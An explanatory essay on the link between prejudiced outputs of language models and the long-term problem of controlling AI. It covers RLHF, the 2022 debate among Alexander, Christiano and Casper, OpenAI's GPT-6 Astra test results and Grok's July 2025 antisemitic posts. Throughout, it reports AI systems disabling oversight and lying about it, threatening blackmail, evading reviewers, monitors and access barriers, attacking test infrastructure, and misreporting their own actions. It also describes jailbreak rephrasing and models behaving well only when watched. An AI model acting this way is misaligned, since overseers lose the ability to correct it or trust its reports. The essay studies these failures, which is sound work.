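# Prejudiced outputs of language models and the long-term problem of controlling AI

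## Prejudiced outputs, the control problem and three views of the link

Language models are programs that produce text by predicting the likely continuation of a passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them, and organisations also use them to sort job applications, write software and carry out computer tasks with little supervision. Two concerns about these systems have developed in parallel. The first is prejudiced outputs, which are text or decisions that demean, stereotype or disadvantage people because of the group they belong to. The second is the control problem, which is how to ensure that AI systems, including ones more capable than people, do what their developers intend and remain open to correction.

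In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted a series of antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". The episode is one of the main examples in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI.

Loss of control is largely a fear about future systems. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), more than a hundred independent experts describe scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Some researchers think this could end in human extinction, and others find the idea implausible. Models have shown small parts of this behaviour in laboratory experiments. In one, a model instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism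 and then made false statements about what it had done.

A chatbot's prejudiced post on a social network and an AI system that nobody can switch off are both cases of a system doing something its developer, at least by the developer's own account, did not want, though they look very different. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses an intermediate case, in which an early version of a leading chatbot told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you". The report classes this as behaviour that nobody intended and says it is unclear whether such failures foreshadow worse ones. The same uncertainty applies to racist and sexist outputs.

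### How developers build a chatbot, and where prejudice gets in

A developer starts by collecting text, much of it from the internet and digitised books. According to the previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), training data are overwhelmingly in English and from Western cultures, leave out oral traditions, and underrepresent people of certain ages, races and disabilities. Developers can rebalance the text or filter out abuse, but filters are biased too. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks on harm from algorithms. It cites findings that toxicity classifiers, programs that flag abusive language, are more likely to mark descriptions of disability or of gay and transgender people as toxic, so a filter built on such a classifier would remove text about the people it was meant to protect.

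In the next stage, pretraining, the model processes a very large amount of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty is usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token.

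A hypothetical example shows how this can produce a stereotype. Suppose that in the training text, 70 of every 100 sentences beginning "the doctor said that" continue with "he" and 30 with "she". The average penalty over those sentences is smallest when the model gives "he" a probability of exactly 0.7, so the model learns a stereotype by learning its text correctly. If the finished chatbot always picks the most likely word, it will continue such sentences with "he" every time, rather than 70 per cent of the time as in the text.

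Pretraining produces a base model, which will continue a racist pamphlet about as readily as a recipe. Developers then fine-tune the model to answer questions by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as sample answers to common questions. This reduces prejudice if the examples are polite and accurate, but introduces a slant if the examples have one.

Most developers then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It runs in three steps:

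1. People rate or compare different answers to the same prompt.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings.
3. The developer adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

RLHF makes slurs rarer if raters mark them down, but it teaches the model what these particular raters like. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* lists it as a possible source of new bias, depending on who gives the feedback. RLHF also uses raters' approval as a proxy for quality. In an experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, systems trained on people's feedback became more persuasive to the people judging them, but their answers were not correct more often. The training also may not carry over to requests unlike those the developer tried. For example, researchers have bypassed safety training by rephrasing a harmful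 request in the past tense.

The operator adds the last layer after training. It consists of a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's message, and may also include filters that block certain inputs or outputs. A system prompt is easy to change, so editing it is the quickest way to suppress a prejudice or introduce one. Before Grok's antisemitic posts, its system prompt included an instruction not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated.

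Attempts to suppress prejudiced outputs can also go too far. Google's Gemini produced pictures of ethnically diverse German soldiers in the Second World War and of women of colour as US senators in the 1800s. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* suggests this may have happened because someone tried to ensure racial diversity in the images and did not foresee requests for historical scenes.

### Insults and lost opportunities

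Researchers on algorithmic bias commonly separate harms of representation from harms of allocation. Shelby and colleagues describe representational harms as beliefs about social groups that reinforce unjust hierarchies and are reproduced in a system's inputs and outputs. Slurs and stereotypes are examples. So is a pattern the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney reported in 2013, in which online searches for names common among Black Americans brought up more advertisements containing the word "arrest" than searches for names common among white Americans.

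Allocative harms occur when a system withholds information, opportunities or resources from groups that have historically been worse off. Examples in the literature include a program that ranks men's CVs above women's and systems that wrongly deny people of colour mortgages, welfare benefits and kidney transplants.

The first kind of harm can contribute to the second, since how a model represents a group shapes its decisions about members of that group. The first is much easier to notice. A screenshot is enough to expose a slur, whereas an investigator usually has to compare many decisions about otherwise similar people to find a pattern, because a single rejected application proves very little. A developer who trains only against offensive language could therefore end up with a polite model whose decisions still discriminate by race.

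### Control, and two meanings of "alignment"

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three requirements for a severe loss of control. The system must have capabilities that could undermine human control, such as the ability to deceive overseers and carry out long plans. It must have a propensity to use them that way. And people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity, for instance with access to cloud computers. A prejudiced output requires much less, because even a crude model that can't plan can produce a slur or reject a loan application.

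Propensity might connect the two problems, and there are two standard accounts of how a bad propensity arises. In goal misspecification, the target that developers train towards is a poor proxy for what they want. For example, developers want accurate and helpful answers, but training on next-word prediction rewards good imitation of the text. In goal misgeneralisation, the target is fine but the model learns the wrong goal from its training. For example, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot instead of the coin.

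"Alignment" is the usual word for getting a system's propensities right, and people use it in two senses. Christiano (2022), in *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, uses the narrow sense, in which alignment is the technical problem of getting a system to try to do what its designer wants. In the wider sense, an aligned system has good values, or behaves in a way that is good for society as a whole. The wider sense raises the question of whose values count, which the narrow sense leaves to the designer.

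A lender who dislikes immigrants could order a model that refuses them loans. Suppose the model refuses them every time, conceals nothing from the lender and stops when told to. It would be perfectly aligned in the narrow sense but badly misaligned in the wider sense, and in many countries its refusals would also be illegal. Better control over the model would only make it discriminate more reliably.

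If a company wants its chatbot to insult nobody and the chatbot produces slurs anyway, it is misaligned even in the narrow sense. Christiano lists this among the ways existing systems already do things their designers don't want.

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes a hypothetical model meant to help expectant mothers in rural Malawi but trained on data from mothers in urban Canada. The designer wants good advice for these women, and the model may be "trying" to give it, so far as the word applies to software, but it lacks the knowledge. Under the narrow definition this is a failure of competence, although the women are still worse served because of where they live.

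A prejudiced output might be something the designer wanted, something the designer tried to prevent, or a product of ignorance. Only the second is good evidence of an alignment failure in the narrow sense, and it can be hard for an outsider to tell the three apart.

### Three views

Researchers disagree widely about how the two problems are related. Their positions fall roughly into a separate view, a continuity view and a symptom view.

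| View | Causes | Remedies | What one would expect to observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Prejudice comes from slanted text, slanted raters and developers' choices. Loss of control would come from capable systems pursuing goals that nobody chose. | Better data, bias audits and discrimination law for prejudice; tests for deception and limits on access for control. | Reducing bias leaves deception and resistance to correction unchanged, and the reverse. |
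| Continuity | Both come from the same gaps between what people need and what developers build, at different stakes. | Shared technical methods, audits, laws and institutions. | Methods built for bias also work, with some adaptation, on behaviour that matters for control. |
| Symptom | Developers cannot reliably set what a model does, and prejudice is an early place where this shows. | A dependable way of setting behaviour. Suppressing particular outputs is not enough. | Prejudice returns in situations the developer did not train for, and small changes to a model have wide effects that nobody predicted. |

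The separate view owes a lot to Christiano, who wrote in 2022 during the argument after ChatGPT's release. He worried that companies would present extremely bland chatbots as alignment successes, and that people who found them irritating would turn against alignment research as a whole. If the technical problem were solved, each developer could choose for itself whether its systems discuss politics or produce sexual content. What a chatbot should say is then a question for companies, customers and legislators, but nearly all of them should agree to avoid a system that might kill everyone. Christiano also sees a link between the two problems, because he thinks that researchers can test alignment methods on the failures of present systems and that this may help prevent an AI takeover later.

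Research is organised as if the two problems were separate. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics, where most work on discrimination appears, and half from AI safety, where most work on loss of control appears. They scored the papers with a language model, checked a sample themselves, and found that 95.4 per cent did not engage in substance with the other field. This is weak evidence that the problems themselves are separate, because two groups of researchers can work on the same problem for years without reading each other's work.

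In *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term applications*, a 2022 reply to Christiano, Casper argued that the two problems are continuous. He found it hard to imagine society dealing well with discriminatory AI without developing tools and rules that would be useful again at higher stakes. In his view, discrimination cases would force courts and legislators to define harm and provide ways to seek redress, and the resulting bureaucracy would hinder other risky systems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest a more theoretical link, asking as a research question whether present bias and future loss of control lie on one "continuum of power asymmetry and loss of human agency".

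The difficulty for the continuity view is that some systems may hide their faults from auditors. A biased hiring model does not normally behave better because an auditor is watching, but some models already identify test prompts as tests, and the severe scenarios involve systems that actively undermine oversight. An audit that works on the hiring model could fail on such a system, so the continuity view needs examples of methods that transfer from one to the other.

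MIRI takes the symptom view. Its memo describes modern AI systems as "grown" by automated processes rather than designed and coded by people. When something goes wrong, engineers patch it by trial and error with little insight into the cause. MIRI counts Grok's antisemitism, along with blackmail in experiments and cheating on programming tests, among the clear early signs that the technology is very hard to control. Readers can accept part of the premise without sharing MIRI's forecast of extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also states that no training method yet makes AI systems dependably do what their developers intend, and that the reasons for a given output often remain unknown.

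Almost any bad output can seem to confirm the symptom view, but two kinds of observation would count against it. A developer might remove a prejudice in every setting and without side effects. Or investigators might trace a prejudiced output to an instruction that somebody gave deliberately, which would mean that the model was under control but the wrong person was instructing it.

The continuity and symptom views are easy to confuse because both posit a common cause, but they differ on what counts as success. If a company trains its chatbot to stop producing slurs, on the continuity view this is practice for harder cases, while on the symptom view the company may only have hidden the evidence of a problem that remains. One view doesn't have to fit every prejudice, since bad advice from missing data and slurs from a chatbot that was trained to be polite could well have different explanations.

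The two problems might also be related in ways that do not depend on a shared cause. Present harms could accumulate into a catastrophe, and the two problems could compete for attention and money. Both possibilities come up in public and political disputes over AI.

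## ChatGPT in 2022 and the dispute over what a racist answer shows

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, after using RLHF to train it to refuse requests for racist, violent or otherwise harmful text. Users got round the refusals almost at once and posted screenshots of the chatbot producing bigoted text or explaining how to commit crimes.

The training generalised to some extent. A model that learns not to say it loves racism also becomes less likely to say it loves sexism, even if nobody trained it on sexism. But some users got bigoted answers just by wording or formatting a request strangely, which would not have worked on a polite person.

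Earlier chatbot releases had gone much the same way. Journalists would trick the new chatbot into saying something racist and write an article about it, and the company would withdraw the product or promise to do better. Some readers thought preventing such answers was vital, while others found the effort embarrassing. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2022 that both groups should be worried, because the answers showed that the companies could not control their AIs.

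### Alexander's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. OpenAI badly wanted a chatbot that journalists could not trick into racist statements.
2. It put very capable people and the best alignment techniques they knew to work on the problem.
3. Users got the statements out of the chatbot anyway.
4. People in the field freely admitted to Alexander that they had no better technique in reserve for later systems, which might be much smarter and run vital infrastructure.
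5. So the leading AI companies cannot control their AIs, and this is bad whatever one thinks of offensive speech.

Racism is relevant to this argument only because it was what OpenAI was trying hardest to prevent. If the company had not cared, a racist answer would have been no evidence about OpenAI's abilities, so the argument needs its first two steps.

Alexander also disputed the idea that a clever enough AI would solve the problem by understanding what its makers wanted. ChatGPT could already explain its rules and the reasons for them, then break them. When users asked it to play a well-known advocate of AI safety, it explained in his voice why its own conduct was wrong and carried on. Alexander had heard rumours that more capable models did a little better, so he did not rule out that greater intelligence might help somewhat.

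The step from the third point to the fifth is open to challenge. A user who tricks a chatbot into a racist rant gets what they asked for, whereas in the severe loss-of-control scenarios a system pursues something nobody asked for. ChatGPT's failures showed that OpenAI could not enforce its own rules against a determined user. This failure of control is enough to support Alexander's conclusion about the companies, but it is poor evidence that the model had aims of its own.

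### Six thousand examples to halve an error rate

Alexander took his numbers from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. Redwood had tried to train a story-writing model never to include violent scenes, however strongly the prompt suggested them. Its researchers had to find and train against about 6,000 wrong responses to halve the number that turned up per unit of time. After the training, clever users could still get the model to write violent scenes.

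Alexander guessed that another 6,000 examples might halve the rate again, but that it might never reach zero. If he is right, ten batches, or 60,000 examples, would cut the rate by a factor of about a thousand (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The main obstacle would be finding the failures to use as examples. Each time the rate halves, the next 6,000 take twice as long to find, so the tenth batch would take 512 times as long as the first. This extrapolates from a single halving, and developers have since sped up the search by training models to attack other models.

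How low the failure rate must be depends on how much harm a failure does. Suppose a chatbot gives ten million answers a day and one in a million is a racist insult, so that it insults ten people a day. The company can apologise to them and use the ten answers in the next round of training.

Now suppose a system with the same failure rate makes decisions where one failure would be irreversible. If each decision fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* decisions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million, the chance of at least one failure in a million decisions is about 63 per cent. Halving *p* only lowers that chance to 39 per cent. To get it below 1 per cent, *p* must fall to about one in a hundred million, which takes seven halvings, and the developer can't collect the examples by waiting for real disasters.

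Alexander thought that OpenAI's approach might work for ChatGPT and the next few products. He added, with some sarcasm, that it might even work for armed drones if the makers could compensate the victims' families while they collected more examples. But he thought it would fail once a single error could be disastrous.

### When the training works

Alexander thought RLHF could do damage even where it succeeded. He assumed that OpenAI had told its raters to reward answers that were helpful, true and inoffensive, but these aims sometimes conflict. When ChatGPT did not know something, it tended to make up an answer, since a confident answer looks more helpful than an admission of ignorance. In another exchange, it gave a false answer to avoid acknowledging that men are taller than women on average. Most people would not mind this fact, but the question resembled an offensive one. A company that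 penalised unhelpful answers might therefore get more false ones. If it then penalised false answers, it might get more offensive ones, and so on in a circle.

Alexander was also concerned about systems more capable than ChatGPT. RLHF can only correct behaviour that the raters see, so it depends on the system misbehaving as often when it is observed as when it is not. He thought ChatGPT was too simple to exploit this, but a smarter system trying to avoid correction could behave well under observation and misbehave later.

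This also limits what a racist answer can show. Users can see and record a chatbot's slurs, and developers can train against them. A system that hid its faults would produce no such examples and could have a failure rate of zero in tests, so the arithmetic of the previous section would not apply to it.

Alexander predicted that OpenAI would probably solve its immediate public relations problem. ChatGPT might become as secure as most software, which an intelligence agency or a few obsessives can break but everyone else uses as intended. He feared the company would then have no reason to change its methods until they failed at something important, and he hoped the first such failures would be small.

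He therefore called on people who wanted less racist AI now and people who feared being killed by AI in twenty years to work together immediately. He argued that neither group could get what it wanted while companies did not know how to control their systems. This is a good reason to cooperate when a company is trying and failing to remove a prejudice. It is a much weaker reason for opponents of discrimination when the company does not want to remove the prejudice, as with the hypothetical lender who dislikes immigrants.

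### Christiano's reply

During the same dispute, Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF, granted that existing systems are misaligned and make useful test cases for alignment research. He was particularly interested in training AI to be honest, since honesty will become harder to train and more important once people can no longer check a system's statements themselves.

He disagreed about what alignment is for. He cared about it mainly because he thought that, without it, AI was reasonably likely to cause an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction. He put the total risk at around 10 to 20 per cent. He had personal views on how companies should use alignment techniques in their products, but he did not think it was his job as an alignment researcher to push for them.

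One reader commented on his post that the backlash he feared, from annoyance at bland chatbots to hostility towards alignment research, was already happening on a small scale. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, had delayed version 2.0 to retrain it on pictures with sexual material filtered out. The new version seemed worse at drawing people, presumably because the filter had also removed many ordinary pictures of them. Users were angry, and the reader knew of at least one who had bought a powerful computer to train an alternative. The anecdote is about data filtering rather than RLHF, but it shows how an attempt to make a model inoffensive can lead more people to run unrestricted models.

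Another commenter complained that "alignment" had come to mean making AI express the correct politics. Christiano replied that this was inaccurate even for ChatGPT, since honesty and helpfulness were each a bigger part of the work on it than political correctness.

Christiano expected that solving the technical problem would let each developer choose its models' politics, and several readers doubted that this would be harmless. One wrote that AI developers did not share his values, so an AI aligned with them would certainly not do what he wanted, while an unaligned one might. Christiano answered that people with different values can still make products one likes. Another reader imagined that a few companies, encouraged by governments, would train their models in the same ideology and gain more cultural power than any newspaper or university. Christiano expected competition and the law to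 limit this. He added that anyone who disliked how AI might strengthen their political opponents should oppose AI development itself rather than hope that nobody could control it.

For someone worried about prejudice, these exchanges matter more than the backlash. Christiano's position is consistent, but it leaves discrimination entirely to customers, companies and legislators. Lenders choose the model that assesses loan applicants, so competition among developers will not help a person refused a loan if lenders like what they are buying.

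Christiano and Alexander disagreed less than the dispute around them suggests. Both thought companies could not yet reliably get what they wanted from their models and that this would become dangerous. They differed over publicity. Alexander wanted to use the racist answers to recruit allies, while Christiano worried that alignment would lose support if it became tied to inoffensive chatbots.

### Casper's three reasons for stressing the connection

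Casper called his post a reply to Christiano but not an objection. He agreed that a backlash was possible but gave three reasons for still emphasising present problems.

One reason was that they are important. People who care about health, poverty or animal welfare should also care about whether today's AI treats people well, even where nobody's survival is at stake.

Casper also argued that solving present problems would produce tools and rules for later ones. He hoped the laws on discrimination would also hinder risky systems, and he gave examples from engineering. Safe self-driving cars require ways to detect and handle unusual situations. Good recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media, require methods for working out what people truly want rather than what they seem to want.

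Casper's last point was political. Many critics of the AI safety field worked on present harms, and he thought they should have been its allies. Several people outside the field had told him that its dismissive attitude made them hesitate to join. He considered this attitude a much bigger source of backlash than bland chatbots, but gave no figures. At least one reader argued that researchers concerned with extinction would gain more influence by keeping their distance from critics of bias, because the people building AI regard many of those critics as scolds.

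Christiano accepted much of this. He wrote that some near-term uses of alignment could be top priorities for people who want to do good, and that their users were worth helping and learning from. But he thought that some alignment research does little for the reliability of current systems, and that pretending otherwise would mislead people. He gave the example of his own work on mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to detect when a model reaches its output through an unusual internal process, even if the output looks normal. He said that if people took this for research on preventing car crashes, they would rightly ask why he was not studying the most common causes of crashes. His approach was highly theoretical because he feared that the failures he cared about might be difficult to study until shortly before they became catastrophic.

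Casper was not persuaded. He answered that any misaligned model has some set of inputs that make it behave badly, so he struggled to think of a tool that would find deliberate deception but be useless for ordinary faults. A third participant suggested a detector of untruthfulness, which looks for a gap between what a model represents internally and what it tells the user. A self-driving car, the participant argued, has no such gap, because it isn't choosing to drive worse than it can. Casper replied that the underlying method, which compares a model's internal activity on contrasting inputs, could have quite different uses. They eventually agreed that some improvements to such a detector would help with many problems and others only with truthfulness.

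Prejudice could fall on either side of this line. A model that gives women poor medical advice because its training data included too little about them resembles the car. But if a model outputs that race is irrelevant to a job application and then marks down Black applicants, it might have the kind of gap that a lie detector is meant to find. Researchers have since tested safety tools on biased hiring decisions, which is a better way to settle the matter than the car analogy.

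### Alexander's forecast in 2026

Alexander had predicted that companies would mostly stop the embarrassing answers without learning to control their systems. By late 2026, OpenAI had largely stopped them. His prediction that companies would not learn control had held up less well, though recent events give it some support.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the test results published with the model in September, describes the company's older standard tests for forbidden content as "relatively saturated". Models scored so well on them that they no longer measured much progress. OpenAI now uses difficult conversations based on real traffic, selected because existing models did not yet handle them ideally. Astra did at least as well on these as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate test of requests that combined text with images, Astra scored slightly lower than Sol on hateful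 content, but the difference was not statistically significant.

OpenAI also found that Astra refused fewer harmless requests than earlier models and made substantially fewer factual errors than Sol in conversations where users had previously reported mistakes. Alexander had feared that a company trying to reduce offensive, false and unhelpful answers would keep fixing one problem by making another worse. By OpenAI's own measures, the company had reduced all three at once.

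It had also become harder to get round the training. On a fixed set of adversarial prompts about moderately severe violence, Astra refused 94.7 per cent of the time and Sol 21.6 per cent. The comparison favours Astra, because the prompts came from models that OpenAI had instructed to defeat its earlier systems. But half of them came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data, so Astra had not simply learned to handle that model's prompts. The prompts covered violence, biology and hacking, not racism, and OpenAI ran them without the extra filters that protect its products.

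This is roughly the level of security that Alexander expected. Not every company has reached it, as Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 showed. A model that passes a test for hateful content may also still rank job applicants unfairly.

The record on control is more complicated. In 2026, OpenAI models took part in a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Fortune (2026) reported that one was GPT-5.6 Sol and that an unreleased model, which OpenAI later deactivated, also played a key role. According to OpenAI, the incident arose from very difficult problems in a hacking benchmark, in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models went beyond the exercise, and no user had tricked Sol into a forbidden answer, so the incident is much closer than a racist rant to the failures that worried Alexander.

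OpenAI then tested whether Astra would follow restrictions better. The results below come from deliberately difficult situations, without the safeguards the model has in normal use.

| What the model did in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had just blocked its command | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for another way past a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
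| Attacked a decoy in the test's own infrastructure during extremely hard hacking exercises | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same office work, with instructions on when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |

These are large improvements, and OpenAI built the tests in the first two rows after it had finished training Astra. It had trained the model against cheating in other tasks, but not with decoys like those in the third row. The model had therefore learned something more general than a list of corrected mistakes, which counts against Alexander's picture of a company patching one failure at a time. OpenAI attributed the progress to changes throughout training, from the choice of pretraining text to how it graded answers during reinforcement learning. It also warned that finding no attacks on the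 decoys did not prove that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

OpenAI had planned to bring GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, but it abandoned the release on 28 September. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model was better than earlier ones at finishing hard tasks without human help. But Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

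Neither of the two faults concerned offensive text. This favours the separate view, because a company can evidently get better at preventing insults while its next model gets worse at reporting its own actions. The episode also gives the symptom view some support. OpenAI knew that honesty and staying within a task mattered and had just made progress on them, yet a more capable model still fell short on both.

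Alexander expected companies to keep using their crude strategy until it started failing, and he thought a lot would depend on what they did then. OpenAI withheld a product after its own tests went badly, which is better than he feared, but it did so only after a failure, the Hugging Face breach.

That decision relied on a model misbehaving where testers could see it. OpenAI reads the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, partly to catch misconduct. For passages of similar length, Astra followed instructions about how to write this reasoning 60.9 per cent of the time, against 16.1 per cent for Sol. Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when testers told it to. In simulated programming work, its reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test in 8.83 per cent of cases, up from 2.56 per cent for Sol.

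None of this establishes that Astra behaves well only when watched, and one check by OpenAI is evidence against it. OpenAI compared Sol with GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper member of the new family, and left out every task on which either model or Astra mentioned a possible test in its reasoning. The newer model still received about 37 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. The check would miss any awareness of testing that did not appear in the written reasoning.

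## Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025

Alexander's argument about ChatGPT depended on OpenAI trying hard to prevent racist answers. It is less clear what xAI was trying to do with Grok. According to *MechaHitler*, a documentary by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, countering left-wing bias was one of Musk's main reasons for founding xAI. So when Grok praised Hitler on X, which Musk also owns, some observers thought xAI had lost control of its chatbot, while others thought Grok resembled Musk.

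### Two earlier scandals

xAI had already had trouble with Grok's system prompt. In February 2025, X users discovered a line telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. As Czopek (2025) recounts, an xAI engineer blamed an employee who had made the change without approval, and the company removed the line.

On 14 May, Grok began replying to questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Czopek found no evidence that the South African state had sponsored or organised killings of white farmers. xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* noted that Musk often made similar claims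 about white South Africans. That month, Grok also expressed doubt that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews, and xAI again blamed an unauthorised change.

The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and hire a team to monitor its answers around the clock.

The South African episode is poor evidence for the symptom view because the model was following a political instruction somebody had given it. It followed the instruction so literally that it brought up South Africa when asked about a pitcher's salary.

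### From the update to the shutdown

In the weeks before the July episode, Grok's answers annoyed Musk. One stated that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training. The replies Czopek checked included claims that second-hand smoke does not exist and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths.

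On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over the weekend, the company added two instructions to Grok's published system prompt. One was to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased, and the other was the line about politically incorrect claims.

At about 11 p.m. California time on Monday 7 July, an update to the code around the model began feeding the public Grok account an old set of instructions. Nobody at xAI noticed until the next morning. By then, Grok had answered questions about politics from X users in Poland with obscene abuse of a politician.

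The antisemitic posts spread on 8 July after a fake account with a Jewish-sounding surname celebrated the deaths of children in Texas floods. Grok replied that people with such surnames were behind extreme left-wing hatred "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which twentieth-century figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that neo-Nazi accounts then goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Rosen, Lankford and colleagues, 2025) says that Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

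xAI disabled Grok's text replies at 3:13 that afternoon, just over 16 hours after the update. It launched a new model, Grok 4, the following day as planned.

Late on 11 July, xAI apologised and blamed the update. In the statement, which appears in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". It also said that three lines in the old instructions had caused the problem, none of which was the line that most news reports had blamed.

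| Instruction | When it was in force | Who blamed it |
|---|---|---|
| "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", if well substantiated | In the published prompt from the weekend until 8 July, and in Grok 4's prompt by 11 July | Early news reports, MIRI |
| "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" | In the old instructions, live for 16 hours | xAI |
| Reflect the "tone, context and language of the post" | In the old instructions, live for 16 hours | xAI |
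| Reply "just like a human, keep it engaging" | In the old instructions, live for 16 hours | xAI |

### Did Grok obey a bad instruction?

According to xAI, Grok had largely followed its instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company as saying that it ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see whether the behaviour stopped. The company said that three lines of the instructions had made Grok match the posts it was answering, including any hate speech in the same thread. Musk had already given a similar explanation, saying that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts".

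*No, Grok, No*, Mowshowitz's collection of reactions from the days of the incident, gives some support to this. According to all the reports he had seen, only the public account went wrong, and people who used Grok privately got normal answers. One would expect this if the fault lay in instructions that only the public account received.

If that were the whole explanation, the incident would not be an alignment failure in the narrow sense. A model has no way to detect that its instructions are out of date, so xAI would have made the mistake.

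xAI's experiments can show that Grok would not have behaved this way without the three lines, but they can't rule out that the model also mattered, because a different model might have responded differently to the same lines. 80,000 Hours also found "decent evidence" that xAI had quietly put a new reasoning model behind the public account that weekend. If so, the same lines might have done less harm with the old model.

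Outsiders could not easily check the story either. After the May scandal, xAI had promised to publish its prompts so that the public could see Grok's instructions, but Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about offending people appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts.

### Did it stretch a vague one?

None of the three lines mentions Jews, Hitler or violence. A person running a company's social media account who was told to be engaging and match the tone of each post would still know that the employer did not want praise of Hitler. xAI conceded much of this when it said that the lines led Grok to "ignore its core values in certain circumstances", meaning that a few sentences in a prompt had overridden whatever the company had tried to train into the model.

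This is an alignment failure in the narrow sense. xAI wanted lively replies, and the model produced something that xAI plainly did not want.

Mowshowitz suggests that Grok's first antisemitic remarks could have led to more, because a model's own earlier output is part of the text it continues. After a few of these, the most likely continuation is what a writer of such remarks would say next. Grok could also search X, where screenshots of its worst replies were spreading, so it may have found them and copied the persona they showed.

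Mowshowitz also considered emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it malicious in general. He was writing before xAI published its explanation and had no direct evidence that this had happened to Grok. Researchers have since linked emergent misalignment to internal features for toxic characters.

Some of the posts are weaker evidence than they look. Engadget reports that Grok sometimes referred to the Nazis without being asked. But Mowshowitz warns that messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot may leave out part of what produced a reply. Users were also trying to get outrageous answers and sharing only the successes. Grok praised Hitler when baited, then called him a genocidal monster when asked a follow-up question. This inconsistency looks more like imitation of the text it was given than a settled goal.

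The best evidence that Grok was hard to steer came after the shutdown. Musk spent several hours trying to write a better system prompt and then gave up. *If we don't control the AI industry*, an essay by the psychologist Michael Noetel in Pearls and Irritations, quotes Musk's complaint that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both MechaHitler and a chatbot he considered far too left-wing. This is hard to reconcile with xAI's claim that the underlying model played no part in Grok's praise of Hitler.

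### Did xAI want a slant and get too much of it?

Musk's complaints and the published instructions leave little doubt that he wanted to move Grok to the right. On the morning of 8 July, before most of the Hitler posts, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that Grok had cited the conservative Heritage Foundation in telling a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". In another exchange, which Mowshowitz places before the worst posts, Grok agreed that Jewish executives dominated Hollywood studios and that critics thought this made films subversive. Mowshowitz doesn't give a time for this exchange, but if it came before 11 p.m. on 7 July, the old instructions cannot explain it.

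Commentators disagreed about how much of this result xAI wanted. James Medlock, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called the episode "a case of succeeding at alignment", given what Musk posts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thought this too cynical because MechaHitler made Musk's campaign against "woke" AI look bad and alienated powerful people, and X had stopped Grok from posting almost immediately. Mowshowitz agreed with Yudkowsky but thought that what Musk did want was probably vile.

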